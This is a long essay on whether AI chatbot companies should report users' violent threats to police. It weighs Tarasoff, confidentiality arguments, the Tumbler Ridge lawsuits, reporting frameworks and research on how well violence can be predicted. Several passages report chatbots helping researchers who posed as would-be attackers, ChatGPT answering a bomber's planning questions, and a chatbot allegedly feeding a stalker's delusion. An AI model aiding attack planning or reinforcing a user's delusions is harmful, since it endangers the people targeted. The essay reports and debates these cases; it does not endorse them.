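Justice Clark had made a similar argument in his 1976 dissent from the Supreme Court of California's ruling, where he gave three reasons why treatment depends on confidentiality. People who already fear the stigma of seeing a psychiatrist will stay away if they also fear exposure. Those who do come will hold back what the psychiatrist needs to know. And a patient who has spoken freely will stop trusting a psychiatrist who reports him, ending the relationship that makes treatment work.

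The last of these reasons applies to the patients Kipnis leaves out, those who talk despite the rule. If a therapist reports such a patient, she may lose whatever influence she had over him. That loss matters most when the police visit him and leave, as they did with Poddar.

Few psychiatric patients ever become violent, but Clark thought a "huge" number made threats, partly because therapists encourage patients to voice violent thoughts. A therapist who can't tell which patients will become violent, and who risks a lawsuit only by staying silent, will usually report when in doubt. Clark expected these warnings to disrupt treatment and lead some patients to violence who would otherwise have stayed peaceful. He concluded that the new duty would produce "a net increase in violence".

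Therapists could also protect themselves by having patients confined. Clark quoted an estimate that psychiatrists were already locking up as many as twenty harmless people for each one who would commit a violent act, which is a positive predictive value of about 5%. An AI company can't confine anyone, but if it fears lawsuits like the one over the Florida State shooting, it has a similar reason to refer doubtful cases to the police.

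Clark also thought the court was overruling the legislature. A 1969 California law had made psychiatric treatment records confidential. Legislators amended it in 1970 to let therapists tell the police about patients, but only in narrow circumstances, such as to protect certain elected officials. The majority replied that the law did not cover Poddar's sessions.

He called the increase in violence "certain", but he could not have known that. His sources on confidentiality were mostly the opinions of lawyers and psychiatrists, and the duty was too new for anyone to have seen how patients would respond to it. The majority also lacked this evidence when it dismissed the harm to patients as "uncertain and conjectural".

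### Telling outsiders only with consent

A consent-based policy for an AI service would keep Kipnis's distinction between a report and a warning that the person has agreed to. If a user talked about killing someone, the service would try to discourage them. It might also stop the conversation, offer to connect them with a human crisis worker, or alert a contact they had chosen in advance. If the user refused help and had named no contact, the service would not tell anyone else. OpenAI already uses or has promised versions of all these responses, but it also keeps the option of contacting the police.

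A contact chosen in advance resembles an arrangement Kipnis suggests, in which a patient agrees to protective measures that take effect only under conditions he accepts. It would probably work better for preventing suicide than murder, because a suicidal user may well want a sister or a friend to step in, while someone who means to kill has little reason to sign up. The contact could also be the intended victim.

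Kipnis's case for confidentiality depends on keeping the person talking, so stopping the conversation fits less well with the rest of the position. A chatbot that ends the conversation at the first mention of murder loses the chance to dissuade the user, unless a human takes over at once.

Samaritans, a charity whose volunteers take calls from people in distress in Britain and Ireland, runs on something close to these terms. Some groups under the Samaritans name once promised absolute confidentiality. According to the journal e-Volunteerism, groups in Western Australia and the United States said on their websites that "There are no exceptions", whatever the caller's age or state of mind.

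The British charity no longer goes that far. Samaritans' *What to expect when you talk to us* describes the service as confidential "in most situations and for most people". A volunteer who is worried about a caller's safety first talks with the caller about what they want to do. Samaritans may tell someone else if it believes an adult cannot make decisions for themselves, for example because they don't understand the risk or have lost consciousness during the call. It is more willing to do so for anyone under 18. If a caller identifies a child or vulnerable adult who is being abused, Samaritans may contact other services after discussing it with the caller.

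When an adult may harm themselves, whether Samaritans breaks confidentiality depends mainly on whether the caller can still make their own decisions, and much less on how likely they are to die. Volunteers don't have to predict a suicide, which is a great advantage if such predictions are poor. However, the test doesn't help them decide what to do about a caller who is lucid and calmly intends to kill someone else.

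Samaritans' *Privacy Statement*, last updated in November 2025, allows the charity to report suspected crimes when it can identify the caller, and to report people who threaten its volunteers. A man who gave his name and described a planned murder could not be sure that Samaritans would keep this confidential. The *Helpline confidentiality policy* of CALM, a British helpline, also sets out the rare cases in which it may break confidentiality. Kipnis demands this kind of advance notice from anyone who allows exceptions.

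Samaritans also protects callers in a way that chatbot companies would find hard to copy. Volunteers cannot see a caller's phone number or email address, and callers need not give a name. Central staff can uncover contact details, for example when the police ask for them, but only through a documented process. Someone who logs in to a chatbot has usually already given the company a way to find them. The company could hide users' identities from its reviewers, but that would protect users only if it had firm rules about when to look them up.

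### Searching everyone to find a few

A therapist learns of a threat because a patient chooses to tell her, but an AI company can find threats only by using software to scan users' conversations, including those of people who have made no threats. Suppose that one user in a million is planning an attack, and that the software catches all of them but wrongly flags one harmless user in a thousand. It would then flag about a thousand harmless users for each dangerous one.

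Luke Neilson, of the Canadian legal advocacy group Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms, objects to Bill C-34 in Epoch Times' *Bill C-34’s AI provisions put privacy ... at risk* because he expects people to censor themselves when they want to ask about terrorism, extremist politics, crime or their own mental health. This loss would add to the one Kipnis describes, because it would fall on people who were never dangerous and whose questions were lawful.

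Neilson also fears that the police will obtain private conversations without a warrant. Canada's Supreme Court has recognised that people can reasonably expect privacy in electronic messages, even when a company stores them, so police ordinarily need a judge's permission to read them. If a company volunteers a conversation, the police no longer need that permission. Neilson predicts that companies facing vague duties and heavy fines will hand over conversations in doubtful cases to be safe.

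His argument about warrants is stronger than his prediction about this bill, which would not require companies to notify the police. Yet companies can't be sure how a new regulator will treat those that never make a referral. The more a government presses companies to volunteer users' conversations, the more their referrals resemble searches that no judge has approved.

In *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement*, Al-Sibai asks how OpenAI would guard against someone who poses as an enemy and types violent threats to send armed police to that person's door. She also quotes a public defender, Stephen Hardwick, who points out that defence lawyers often write about crimes and could suffer if AI tools passed on their queries. A human reviewer might recognise a lawyer's draft but would find it harder to spot an impostor because, unlike a therapist,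 the reviewer sees only an account and not the person using it.

Reporting could also spread to other products. *Will Your "Smart" Devices and AI Apps Have a Legal Duty*, a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, discusses an article arguing that the makers of AI therapy apps should have a *Tarasoff* duty. The post accepts that a court could plausibly agree, but questions how far that reasoning would extend. Negligence law already expects people to take care when what they do could help someone cause harm, and a car helps a drunk driver do so. A court could therefore conclude that the car should report erratic driving to the police, or that a voice assistant should report suspicious questions. Legislatures might have to pass laws to prevent this.

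### A privilege for AI conversations

Sam Altman has proposed that the law protect what people tell an AI. According to Business Insider, he suggested an "AI privilege" in an interview with The Atlantic about a planned AI health coach, comparing it to the protection for talks with doctors and lawyers. OpenAI later made the idea company policy in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*, where it argues that conversations with AI need the same level of protection. It is lobbying policymakers for this and developing ways to keep users' data private even from its own employees.

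The International Center for Law & Economics' *AI Privilege* explains that ordinary chats currently have no comparable protection, and that a court can order a company to produce them if they are relevant to a lawsuit. Critics of the proposed privilege reply that existing privileges protect defined professional relationships, in which the professional owes duties of confidentiality and answers to an institution for breaking them. A chatbot company has no such relationship with its users. Peter Swire, a privacy law scholar quoted in Quartz's *Sam Altman knows people don't want to chat a snitch*, would consider a privilege in "limited circumstances", where the chatbot clearly announces that it is acting as a doctor or lawyer.

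OpenAI's calls to the police contradict Altman's wish for therapist-like privacy less than Al-Sibai suggests. A privilege limits what courts can demand, but would not by itself stop a company from calling the police. OpenAI's proposal also includes exceptions, with automated systems to monitor for serious dangers. California's therapists have both a privilege and a duty to protect, so a company could still report users who had the same protection as patients there. Supporters of absolute confidentiality would need a separate rule against reports.

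### A named victim and a dated plan

Suppose a man tells a chatbot that he will shoot his former wife outside her office on Friday. He gives her name, says he has the gun, and refuses to let anyone warn her. Under a policy of absolute confidentiality, the company tells no one. If the chatbot cannot dissuade him, she may die when a phone call could have saved her.

Kipnis accepts that a doctor in this position may have to let someone come to harm. He replies that the objection assumes the man has talked. Under a known reporting rule he might never have done so, and his former wife would be in the same danger without anyone having tried to stop him. Kipnis thinks a profession should choose the policy that prevents the most harm overall and keep to it in the hard cases. A doctor who does so may feel guilty, but in his view she has done nothing wrong. He compares her to a journalist who goes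 to jail to protect a source, and argues that people who can't in good conscience do what a job requires should choose other work. He adds that the doctor can still try to prevent the harm in every way other than reporting.

That last point is weaker for an AI service. A chatbot can argue with the man or urge him to see someone, but it can't prescribe medication or arrange a hospital bed. Confidentiality therefore achieves less with a chatbot, unless the user agrees to talk to a person who can do more.

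Kipnis accepts that doctors have an overriding obligation to prevent public danger, and he argues that complete confidentiality prevents more of it than reporting would. That claim could turn out to be false, because it depends on how many dangerous people a reporting rule would silence, how often a listener can dissuade those who talk, and how often a report prevents an attack. His demand for an honest warning is a moral premise, so no study could refute it.

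An invented example shows how these facts interact. Suppose 100 people who really mean to kill would confide in a service that never reported anyone, and that talking would dissuade 20 of them. If the service instead reported everyone in this group who still talked, its reports would have to succeed this often to prevent as many attacks:

| Dangerous users who fall silent | Dangerous users who still talk | Reports that must prevent an attack |
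|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 22% |
| 30 | 70 | 29% |
| 60 | 40 | 50% |
| 80 | 20 | 100% |

If more than 80 fell silent, even perfect reports could not make up the loss. But if talking dissuaded only 5 of the 100 and 60 fell silent, reports would need to work only 12.5% of the time. The table leaves out the harm mistaken reports do to people who were never going to attack anyone, which would count further against reporting.

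It is especially hard to observe how many people stop confiding. Jones notes that medicine seems to work well enough despite its many exceptions to confidentiality, which counts against Kottow and Kipnis. But doctors meet only the patients who come, and hear only what those patients choose to say. Jones also suggests that trust may survive many small exceptions and then collapse suddenly. If so, a service could loosen its rules for years before it saw any effect.

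## The case for reporting threats

Most people would want a company to call the police about a man who says he will shoot his former wife on Friday. Supporters of reporting disagree about less obvious cases. In the narrow version of their view, a company tells the police only about serious, credible and imminent threats to other people, and only after a human has read the conversation. In the broad version, the company reports sooner, or the law requires it to report. Supporters of both versions draw on the majority opinion in *Tarasoff*, in which the judges responded to objections that therapists cannot predict violence and that patients need confidentiality.

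### A life against a confidence

The American Psychiatric Association and other professional bodies told the Supreme Court of California that therapists' predictions of violence were wrong more often than right, usually because they predicted violence that did not occur. The majority accepted that prediction is difficult but replied that doctors of every kind make uncertain judgments, and that the law requires them to have only the skill that others in their field ordinarily have.

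The majority then weighed the damage a needless warning may do to a patient's treatment against the death that may follow if no warning is given. It called needless warnings "a reasonable price to pay" for the lives that might be saved. It gave the example of a patient who expects to try to assassinate the President, and doubted that his therapist would be free to stay silent merely because she couldn't be sure he would go through with it.

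A year earlier, the same court had required proof beyond reasonable doubt before the state could confine someone as a mentally disordered sex offender, because psychiatric predictions were unreliable. The majority saw no conflict, since warning a victim doesn't confine anyone. By this reasoning, how sure a therapist must be depends on the action she is considering. That principle suits AI companies because they can choose among many responses, from ending a chat to calling the police.

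The majority's reasoning gives less support to police referrals. The majority had in mind a warning given "discreetly" that preserved as much of the patient's privacy as possible, and it said therapists should not routinely reveal threats, because patients carry out so few of them. A company's referral goes straight to the police, and in Darren Zhou's case it led to an arrest. A mistaken referral can therefore harm a user more than a quiet phone call to a possible victim would. The majority also never said how many needless warnings saving one life would justify.

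### Reporting only what is imminent

New York University's Center on Tech Policy has proposed a framework for chatbots that separates what a company does itself from what it tells the government. The title refers to two American telephone numbers, 988 for people in crisis and 911 for emergencies. According to the Social Science Research Council's *Between 988 and 911*, which summarises the report, the framework has these main parts:

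- The company refers credible, specific and imminent threats of serious violence to the authorities, after a human has reviewed them.
- The company decides for itself how to respond to content that is concerning but not clearly illegal.
- Where violent talk is linked to a personal crisis, 988 may be a better source of help.
- The company must have a policy for escalating cases of possible violence, publish it and follow it. It has no general duty to monitor users.

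The case for treating account closures and police referrals differently is much like the majority's case for treating warnings and confinement differently. A user who loses an account by mistake can appeal or switch to another chatbot, but a mistaken referral may bring armed officers to the user's door. A service can therefore reasonably close an account on weaker evidence than it would need to call the police.

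Human review matters because software has trouble telling a plan from a story. In *The chatbot murder guide* (Dominican Republic Post, 2026, reprinted from Al Jazeera), Fazl Barez, an AI safety researcher at Oxford, gives the example of a novelist working out how a murder might unfold. He does not think current models can reliably tell whether a conversation is hypothetical or likely to lead to harm. If the threshold is too low, the software will flag the novelist too. A reviewer who reads the whole conversation may see at once that it is about a book.

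On December 3, 2026, 21 American prosecutors asked OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and other companies to have humans review high-risk conversations about firearms, and to refer serious threats to the police or to mental health crisis teams (ABC News, *Prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence*, 2026). They complained that OpenAI has no mandatory policy of alerting the police about users who indicate a plan to hurt others.

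The New York University framework would meet part of that complaint, because a company would have to follow its published policy. Users could also find out in advance what the company would report, which would partly provide the honest warning Kipnis demands. But the word "specific" sets a higher threshold for reporting than OpenAI's current practice. OpenAI no longer requires a user to have revealed a target, means and timing, so it may already refer people whom the framework would leave to the company's discretion.

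### Whether imminence comes too late

Supporters of the broad version object most to the word "imminent". The rule in *Tarasoff* requires a "serious danger of violence", but not an imminent one. Poddar told his therapist about his plan about two months before the killing, while Tatiana was still in Brazil. A therapist who could report only imminent threats might have had to wait until she came home.

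The Tumbler Ridge attack came eight months after OpenAI banned the shooter's account. If the account contained signs of a real plan, a report at the time of the ban would have given the police eight months to visit, look for weapons and involve the family. A rule that makes a company wait until an attack is days away before reporting would give up most of that time. It would also work only if the user was still talking to the same chatbot when the plan was nearly ready.

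Attackers may also never state a target, means and time together. Matthew Livelsberger, a soldier, shot himself in a Tesla Cybertruck packed with explosive material outside a Las Vegas hotel on New Year's Day 2025, and the blast injured seven bystanders. Five days earlier he had asked ChatGPT about an explosive, where to buy supplies along his route, and which phones he could activate without giving personal information. OpenAI found the conversation only after the police identified him. In the questions quoted in *When chatbots are used to plan violence*, a New York Times article reprinted by The Star, he doesn't name a target or a date.

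However, removing the word "imminent" alone would not have caught Livelsberger. He had asked how much of the explosive he could legally buy, and people ask that for innocent reasons too. To refer him, OpenAI would have had to treat a group of suspicious but possibly lawful questions as a threat, which is a much bigger change than referring users whose plans have a distant date.

Imminence can also serve as a proxy for likelihood. A man who says he will attack next year has a year to change his mind, get help or lose interest, so a reviewer has less reason to believe he will do it. But a detailed plan for next spring may be more dangerous than an angry message about tonight. A company could therefore drop the time limit and assess directly how likely the attack is, which is much how Renke reads the Canadian judgment in *Smith v. Jones*. The company would then rely on the word "credible" alone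 to exclude unlikely threats.

### When a company has already banned the user

The Tumbler Ridge families argue more simply that OpenAI had already decided the shooter was too dangerous to have an account. Survivors who sued in September contend that the company should have called the police when it shut the account down (The New York Times, 2026).

The earlier suits allege more. According to Michigan Public (2026), a complaint filed in April for Maya Gebala, a badly injured 12-year-old, alleges that OpenAI's software flagged the account for "gun violence activity and planning", that a safety team then urged managers to notify the authorities, and that the company's leaders chose to deactivate the account instead. According to Bond (2026), the thirty suits filed on September 2 accuse executives of putting the company's image ahead of public safety.

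No court has tested these allegations, and OpenAI gave the Canadian government a different account, saying that its reviewers had found no credible and imminent planning. Both accounts could be partly true if some employees wanted to call the police and others thought the evidence did not meet the company's own standard.

A ban is limited evidence that staff expected violence, because a reviewer can ban someone for writing gory threats without believing that the person will carry them out. If OpenAI had to refer everyone it banned over violence, it might send the police many people who had only broken its rules. The families' argument is much stronger if staff banned the user because they thought she was planning an attack, as the April complaint alleges.

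The police may also know things the company doesn't. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI sued over failure to report threat before deadly B.C. shooting* (2026) mentions that police had dealt with the shooter before. Officers could have compared a referral with their own records, while OpenAI had only the conversations. Even a weak warning may be useful to police who already have another reason to worry about someone.

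British Columbia's officials have sided with the families. Premier David Eby suggested that OpenAI may have had a chance to prevent the shooting. On September 21, the province and the local school board sued OpenAI and Altman in San Francisco. According to *B.C. sues OpenAI* (Sharma, 2026), they want to recover public spending on policing, health care and a replacement school, and theirs is the 38th Tumbler Ridge case in that court. Their first claim, which relies on *Tarasoff*, is that OpenAI negligently failed to warn the police.

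The province's attorney general has also asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code so that someone is accountable when AI contributes to harm (The Canadian Press, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*, 2026). This change would go well beyond Bill C-34, which would not require companies to notify anyone.

### Making it a legal duty

In *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age*, Anat Lior (2026), a law professor at Drexel University, argues that courts should recognise a "relatively narrow" legal duty for AI companies to sometimes protect or warn people. In a later article, *AI is already helping people plan mass shootings*, Lior (2026) suggests that the duty should arise only when software has flagged a user and humans have reviewed the flag. Her rule would resemble the narrow version, except that victims could sue a company that ignored it.

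Lior thinks such a duty would also simplify lawsuits. Courts currently have to decide whether a chatbot is a product and whether its design is defective, and both questions are hard when nobody fully understands how the model works. In a negligence claim, they would instead decide whether the company knew that someone was in danger and did enough about it.

Lior applies this to the case of Jonathan Gavalas, who killed himself in October 2025. His father's suit alleges that Google flagged his account for sensitive content 38 times in five weeks but never restricted it, even after he uploaded photographs of knives. Lior would consider extending the duty to cover people who may harm themselves, perhaps by having users name an emergency contact. For adults, this would resemble the trusted contact OpenAI has promised and would be less intrusive than calling the police.

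Tim Marple, who used to work on OpenAI's investigations team, wants companies to report much earlier. He thinks the police, not a company's employees, should decide whether a threat is credible. He would make chatbot companies file suspicious-activity reports, as banks must when a transaction may be linked to a crime. Marple also suspects a conflict of interest. If a chatbot has given a user useful ideas for an attack, reporting the conversation shows the police what the company's product did, so a company that writes its own reporting rule has a reason to keep such conversations private.

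Marple's proposal could produce a very large number of reports. When OpenAI had about 800 million weekly users, reporting one in 100,000 of them each week would have meant 8,000 reports a week to the police. In the third quarter of 2026, the company made about 15 referrals a week. Mike German, a former FBI agent, warns that the police can do little with reports that are not "timely, relevant and actionable".

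Sean Zadig, Yahoo's chief information security officer, raises an American version of Neilson's worry about warrants. If the law requires companies to look for crimes, courts may treat them as agents of the government and their searches as unconstitutional, which might make the evidence unusable in court. Zadig still thinks companies have an ethical obligation to act on threats they become aware of.

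Lior's narrower duty would avoid some of these problems, but it might discourage companies from reviewing flags. If a company becomes liable only after its staff review a flag, it can reduce its risk by reviewing fewer. Lior expects courts to reject deliberate ignorance as a defense when a company has clear evidence that serious harm is occurring. But a court would need to tell deliberate ignorance from an honest decision to protect users' privacy, and a company could claim in either case that it was protecting privacy.

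### Therapists and AI companies compared

Lior argues that the duty is in some ways easier to justify for an AI company than for a therapist. A therapist who warns a victim breaks a promise of confidentiality that her profession and the law both protect. AI companies have promised their users much less confidentiality, and American law protects those users' conversations only weakly. In December 2026, a federal judge found that OpenAI had not shown that the Stored Communications Act applies to ChatGPT, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026).

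But weak legal protection doesn't show that users expect no privacy. Many may not know how little the law protects them when they tell a chatbot things they would tell no one else. Lior acknowledges that critics often see weak online privacy as a failure of the law. Her argument would also be weaker if Altman persuaded legislators to create a privilege for conversations with AI.

The duty may also suit AI companies because they have no treatment to disrupt. Clark's dissent depended on patients losing a therapist who might have kept them from violence. For many users, losing a chatbot matters less. But some use a chatbot in place of a therapist. In Tech Policy Lab's *If chatbots are therapists, what are obligations?* (2026), law professor Ryan Calo wonders whether a therapist's duty might be appropriate in those cases. Clark's warning also applies best to these users, because they have the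 most to lose if they stop confiding.

A chatbot might also help a user plan a murder, which a therapist normally would not do. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, had researchers pose as would-be attackers and question ten leading chatbots. According to ASIS International, eight chatbots helped in more than half of their responses, while Claude discouraged the researchers in 76% of its responses. The group published these results in March 2026, and companies have since released newer models.

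Help of this kind matters legally because the old rule that people have no duty to control others protects bystanders, and a company whose chatbot made an attack easier would have trouble presenting itself as one. The *Tarasoff* majority began from the principle that people must take reasonable care when their own conduct endangers others. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs accordingly accuse OpenAI of aiding the shooter as well as failing to warn. OpenAI replies that ChatGPT refused her requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. That many refusals is evidence that its safeguards often worked, but it also raises the question of how many refusals should lead a company to look more closely.

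However, an AI company has never examined the user. A therapist can ask a patient whether he owns a gun, watch him answer and see him again next week, while a reviewer at an AI company usually has only the text. Zadig says that judging a threat properly requires finding out where the user lives, what he has posted elsewhere and whether he has the means to act. Marple replies that a long conversation with a chatbot reveals far more than a search query does. Both can be right, since a reviewer may know a great deal about what a user thinks but almost nothing about whether he can carry out a threat.

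The law is also a problem for supporters of a duty. Lior describes the duty in *Tarasoff* as resting on special knowledge of a serious threat and the ability to act on it. By that reasoning, the campus police who detained Poddar should also have owed Tatiana a duty, but the court held that they did not because there was no special relationship. Plaintiffs therefore need to show that an AI company's relationship with a user is more like a therapist's than a police officer's, or that its product added to the danger.

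Finally, the company may not know who the user or the intended victim is. A therapist knows her patient, and Moore could easily have worked out whom Poddar meant. Someone who talks to a chatbot about shooting strangers may have given a false name and identified no victim, so the company could still tell the police but could not warn anyone in particular.

OpenAI relied on some of these differences on December 7, 2026, when it asked the court to dismiss the Tumbler Ridge suits. It argued that it lacks the special duty of a psychotherapist whose patient seriously threatens "a readily identifiable person". That wording resembles the limit California's legislature placed on therapists' liability in 1985. If a court extended the original 1976 duty to chatbots without a similar limit, an AI company could be liable for failing to foresee an attack in cases where a therapist would not be.

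### Justice Mosk and the unread flag

Justice Mosk's separate opinion in *Tarasoff* would prevent that. He would have held therapists liable only for ignoring a danger they had predicted, not for missing one they "should have" predicted by the standards of their profession. He wrote that the majority's rule would take the law "from the world of reality into the wonderland of clairvoyance", and he asked what those standards were. If psychiatrists could not predict violence reliably, a court had no reliable standard for judging one of them.

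His question is even harder to answer for AI companies. Psychiatrists at least had training, journals and colleagues who could testify about normal practice. People who review chatbot conversations have no established profession, and the companies keep their detailed criteria private. If a jury were asked what a competent reviewer would have done, it would have little to base its answer on except how the case ended.

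Suppose a court had already decided that an AI company can owe a duty to its users' victims. The two rules would then apply roughly as follows:

| What happened at the company | Mosk's rule | The majority's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Software flagged the user, but nobody read the conversation | No duty | A duty, if a competent company would have read it and seen a serious danger |
| A reviewer read it and saw no serious danger | No duty | A duty, if a competent reviewer would have seen one |
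| A reviewer predicted an attack, but managers decided against a report | A duty to warn | A duty to protect |

The first row depends on whether a flag counts as a prediction. A flag marks a conversation as worth reading, and most flagged users may be harmless. It is therefore closer to a nurse asking a doctor to see a patient than to a doctor concluding that the patient will kill someone. If the company set its software to flag only users rated very likely to attack, a flag would be much closer to the prediction Mosk required.

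The Tumbler Ridge dispute is largely about whether the second or third row applies. If reviewers found no credible and imminent planning, as OpenAI says, Mosk's rule would probably protect the company. If its safety team predicted violence and managers overruled it, as the families allege, even Mosk's rule would support a claim. Much the same thing happened in *Tarasoff*, where Moore wanted Poddar confined and his superior stopped it. Mosk doubted that the therapists should have had to do more than tell the police, which the families say OpenAI failed to do.

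A company can also learn of a danger from someone else. In a separate suit, a woman identified as Doe alleges that she reported an abusive ChatGPT user to OpenAI, which called her notice "extremely serious and troubling" but took no further action, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT*. The police later arrested the user, who faces four felony counts for communicating bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon. If OpenAI wrote those words, it would have difficulty arguing that it knew only what its software had flagged, although calling a complaint serious is not quite the same as predicting violence.

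Mosk's rule is fairer to a reviewer who made an honest mistake, but it rewards a company for leaving flags unread. This matters because, according to the Pulitzer Center, OpenAI's review team is small and overwhelmed. The majority's rule would let a court ask whether the team should have been larger, at the risk of judging the company by hindsight. The New York University framework offers a compromise by holding a company to its published procedure. A court could then ask whether anyone read the flag within the promised time, without having to decide whether the reviewer should have foreseen a murder. But unless the law also set a minimum standard, a company could protect itself by promising very little.

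## How accurately clinicians and risk instruments predict violence

The American Psychiatric Association had little research to draw on when it told the *Tarasoff* court that therapists' predictions of violence were wrong more often than right. Researchers could rarely check such predictions, because hospitals kept many of the people they considered dangerous locked up. The sociologist Henry Steadman points out in *Employing Psychiatric Predictions of Dangerous Behavior* that this hid psychiatrists' mistakes, since nobody could see that a detained patient would have been harmless outside. The mistakes became visible when courts forced two states to move hundreds of patients out of maximum security.

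### Patients whom courts released

New York kept Johnnie Baxstrom in a hospital for mentally ill prisoners after his sentence ended in 1961. In 1966 the US Supreme Court ruled that the state had denied him equal protection of the law, and New York had to move 967 other patients from maximum-security hospitals to ordinary mental hospitals. The state had considered them some of its most dangerous patients and had detained them for 14 years on average. Steadman and Joseph Cocozza followed the patients for four and a half years and found that 20% assaulted someone in that time, counting attacks that caused no injury.

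Many of these patients had little chance to be violent outside an institution. After four years, about half were in ordinary mental hospitals, 27% were living in the community and 14% had died, according to *The Community Adjustment and Criminal Activity of the Baxstrom Patients* (1972). Most were also middle-aged, and older patients are less likely to be violent.

In a sample of 98 patients who did reach the community, 14 behaved violently. Age and criminal record separated these 14 from the rest fairly well. Of the 36 patients who were under 50 and had a more serious record, 11 were violent, compared with 3 of the other 62. A rule using only those two facts would have identified 11 of the 14 and wrongly flagged 25 others. The researchers found the rule by searching through these same 98 patients, so it would probably do worse on other patients.

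After a federal court ruled against Pennsylvania in *Dixon v. Attorney General* in 1971, the state had to release or transfer 586 patients from Farview State Hospital. Terence Thornberry and Joseph Jacoby followed patients from this group into the community and found that about 14% injured someone within four years.

Both states had clearly detained many people who would not have hurt anyone. But the hospitals had treated everyone in these groups as dangerous, so the releases cannot show whether psychiatrists can tell a dangerous patient from a safe one. Cocozza and Steadman tested that with New York defendants who were charged with felonies and unfit to stand trial. Court-appointed psychiatrists had judged some of them dangerous and others not, and their predictions were no better than chance. Among the defendants who returned to the community, police arrested 13 of the 96 judged dangerous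 (14%) and 11 of the 70 judged not dangerous (16%) for a violent crime over three years.

### One prediction in three

A Massachusetts team led by Harry Kozol made more accurate predictions. It assessed 435 offenders, most of them convicted of sex crimes, and followed them for about five years. Courts released 49 offenders whom the team considered dangerous, and 35% of them committed a violent offence, compared with 8% of the 386 whom the team had recommended for release.

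Steadman found a flaw in this comparison. Where he could check, the offenders judged dangerous had been free about 13 months longer than those judged safe, which gave them more time to offend. He could not tell how long most of the 435 had been free, so some of the gap may be due to this extra time rather than the team's skill.

The psychologist John Monahan reviewed this research in *Clinical Prediction of Violent Behavior* (1981) and concluded that in the best studies, psychiatrists and psychologists were "accurate in no more than one out of three predictions" of violence. The figure applied to predictions over several years for people in institutions who had a diagnosed mental illness and had already been violent, but others repeated it without those limits. Prison Legal News' *Psychiatry Can't Predict Violent Behavior* quotes a 1982 brief in which the American Psychiatric Association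 told the US Supreme Court that long-term predictions were wrong in at least two out of three cases.

The Court decided the case, *Barefoot v. Estelle*, in 1983. Thomas Barefoot had murdered a police officer in Texas, where a jury could impose the death penalty only if it found that he would probably be violent again. Two psychiatrists who had never examined him testified that he would. The majority called Monahan the "leading thinker" on the subject but still allowed the testimony, leaving juries to decide how much to trust it. Justice Blackmun relied on Monahan's figure in his dissent. *Assessing the Risk of Violence*, by the psychiatrist Douglas Mossman (2000), reports that by 1993 the Court was stating flatly that psychiatric predictions of violence by mentally ill people "are inaccurate".

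Mossman thinks the courts drew the wrong lesson. He imagines an airport metal detector that sounds for 99.9% of armed passengers and 10% of unarmed ones. If one passenger in a thousand carries a weapon, 99% of the alarms are false, yet the detector separates armed from unarmed passengers very well. Similarly, only 11% of Kozol's 435 offenders were violent, so if one in three predictions of violence was right, the people predicted to be violent were three times as dangerous as the average offender in the group.

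"One in three" is a positive predictive value, so it is a poor measure of a clinician's skill unless the base rate is known. Monahan advised clinicians to make base rates a prime consideration.

### Clinicians against chance

*The accuracy of predictions of violence to others* (Lidz, Mulvey and Gardner, 1993) reports the most careful test of ordinary clinicians, conducted in the emergency department of a psychiatric hospital in a large American city. The researchers approached 2,452 patients, and 1,948 agreed to take part. Clinicians thought 357 of the patients followed in the study were likely to be violent towards someone in the next six months. The researchers paired each of these with a patient of the same age, race, sex and admission status who had not caused clinicians that concern.

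They then interviewed the patients, along with someone who knew each patient well, and checked official records. They counted any incident in which a patient laid hands on another person or threatened someone with a weapon. Of the patients predicted to be violent, 53% were violent, compared with 36% of the others. The patients in each pair were matched on age, race and sex, so the difference reflects what the clinicians noticed beyond those facts.

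| Group | Follow-up | Violent among those judged dangerous | Violent among the others | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts offenders (Kozol) | About 5 years | 35% of 49 | 8% of 386 | 4.3 |
| New York defendants (Cocozza and Steadman) | 3 years | 14% of 96 | 16% of 70 | 0.9 |
| Emergency patients (Lidz and colleagues) | 6 months | 53% of 357 | 36% of 357 | 1.5 |

More than half of the emergency clinicians' predictions of violence came true, far above Monahan's one in three, but these clinicians distinguished between patients less well than Kozol's team appeared to. The emergency clinicians' predictions came true more often mainly because violence was so common in both groups, partly because it was defined broadly.

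Their predictions about women were no better than chance. Few later studies have focused on women. Ogonah, Seyedsalehi and colleagues (2023), in *Violence risk assessment instruments in forensic psychiatric populations*, found 50 studies of instruments used on patients leaving secure hospitals. Only two of these studies, with 71 and 45 patients, included only women, and the instruments typically did worse in those two than in studies with mostly male samples. Anyone who applies the usual accuracy figures to a woman is therefore relying mostly on research about men.

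In 1994 Mossman reanalysed the earlier studies using the AUC, which doesn't depend on the base rate, and concluded that clinicians had a modest ability to predict violence. In his 2000 article, he gave average AUCs of 0.69 for predictions covering up to a week, 0.72 for one to six months, and 0.67 for three to five years. The long-term average comes from only four studies that Monahan had reviewed, whose AUCs ranged from 0.48, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.82.

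These averages don't support the common belief that clinicians predict violence much better over the next few days than over the next few years. Mossman's explanation is that much of what makes a person violent, such as age, heavy drinking or a habit of refusing treatment, changes slowly. Rules that require a threat to be imminent may still make sense, because an imminent threat leaves less time for other help, but the short time limit doesn't by itself make the prediction more accurate.

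More information doesn't necessarily help either. *Clinical Prediction of Violent Behavior* describes an experiment in which psychologists predicted students' grades from four facts, then from the same four plus 18 more. With the longer list, their predictions were less accurate but they felt more confident. The experiment tested predictions of grades, not violence, but it is a reason not to assume that reading more of a person's history must improve the forecast.

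### Risk instruments

Researchers designed risk instruments to improve on unstructured clinical judgment. An actuarial instrument, such as the 12-item Violence Risk Appraisal Guide (VRAG), uses a formula to turn item ratings into a score. In structured professional judgment, clinicians work through a list of risk factors and then decide for themselves whether the risk is low, moderate or high. The best-known list is the HCR-20, which has 20 items covering a person's history, present state and future circumstances.

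Researchers in the MacArthur Violence Risk Assessment Study followed 939 patients for 20 weeks after they left psychiatric hospitals in the United States. They built a classification tree, a more flexible method in which each answer determines the next question. According to Mossman, the tree put 257 patients in a high-risk group, of whom 43.6% were violent, and 462 in a low-risk group, of whom 3.9% were. It could not classify the other 220, of whom 20.9% were violent, close to the rate for the whole sample.

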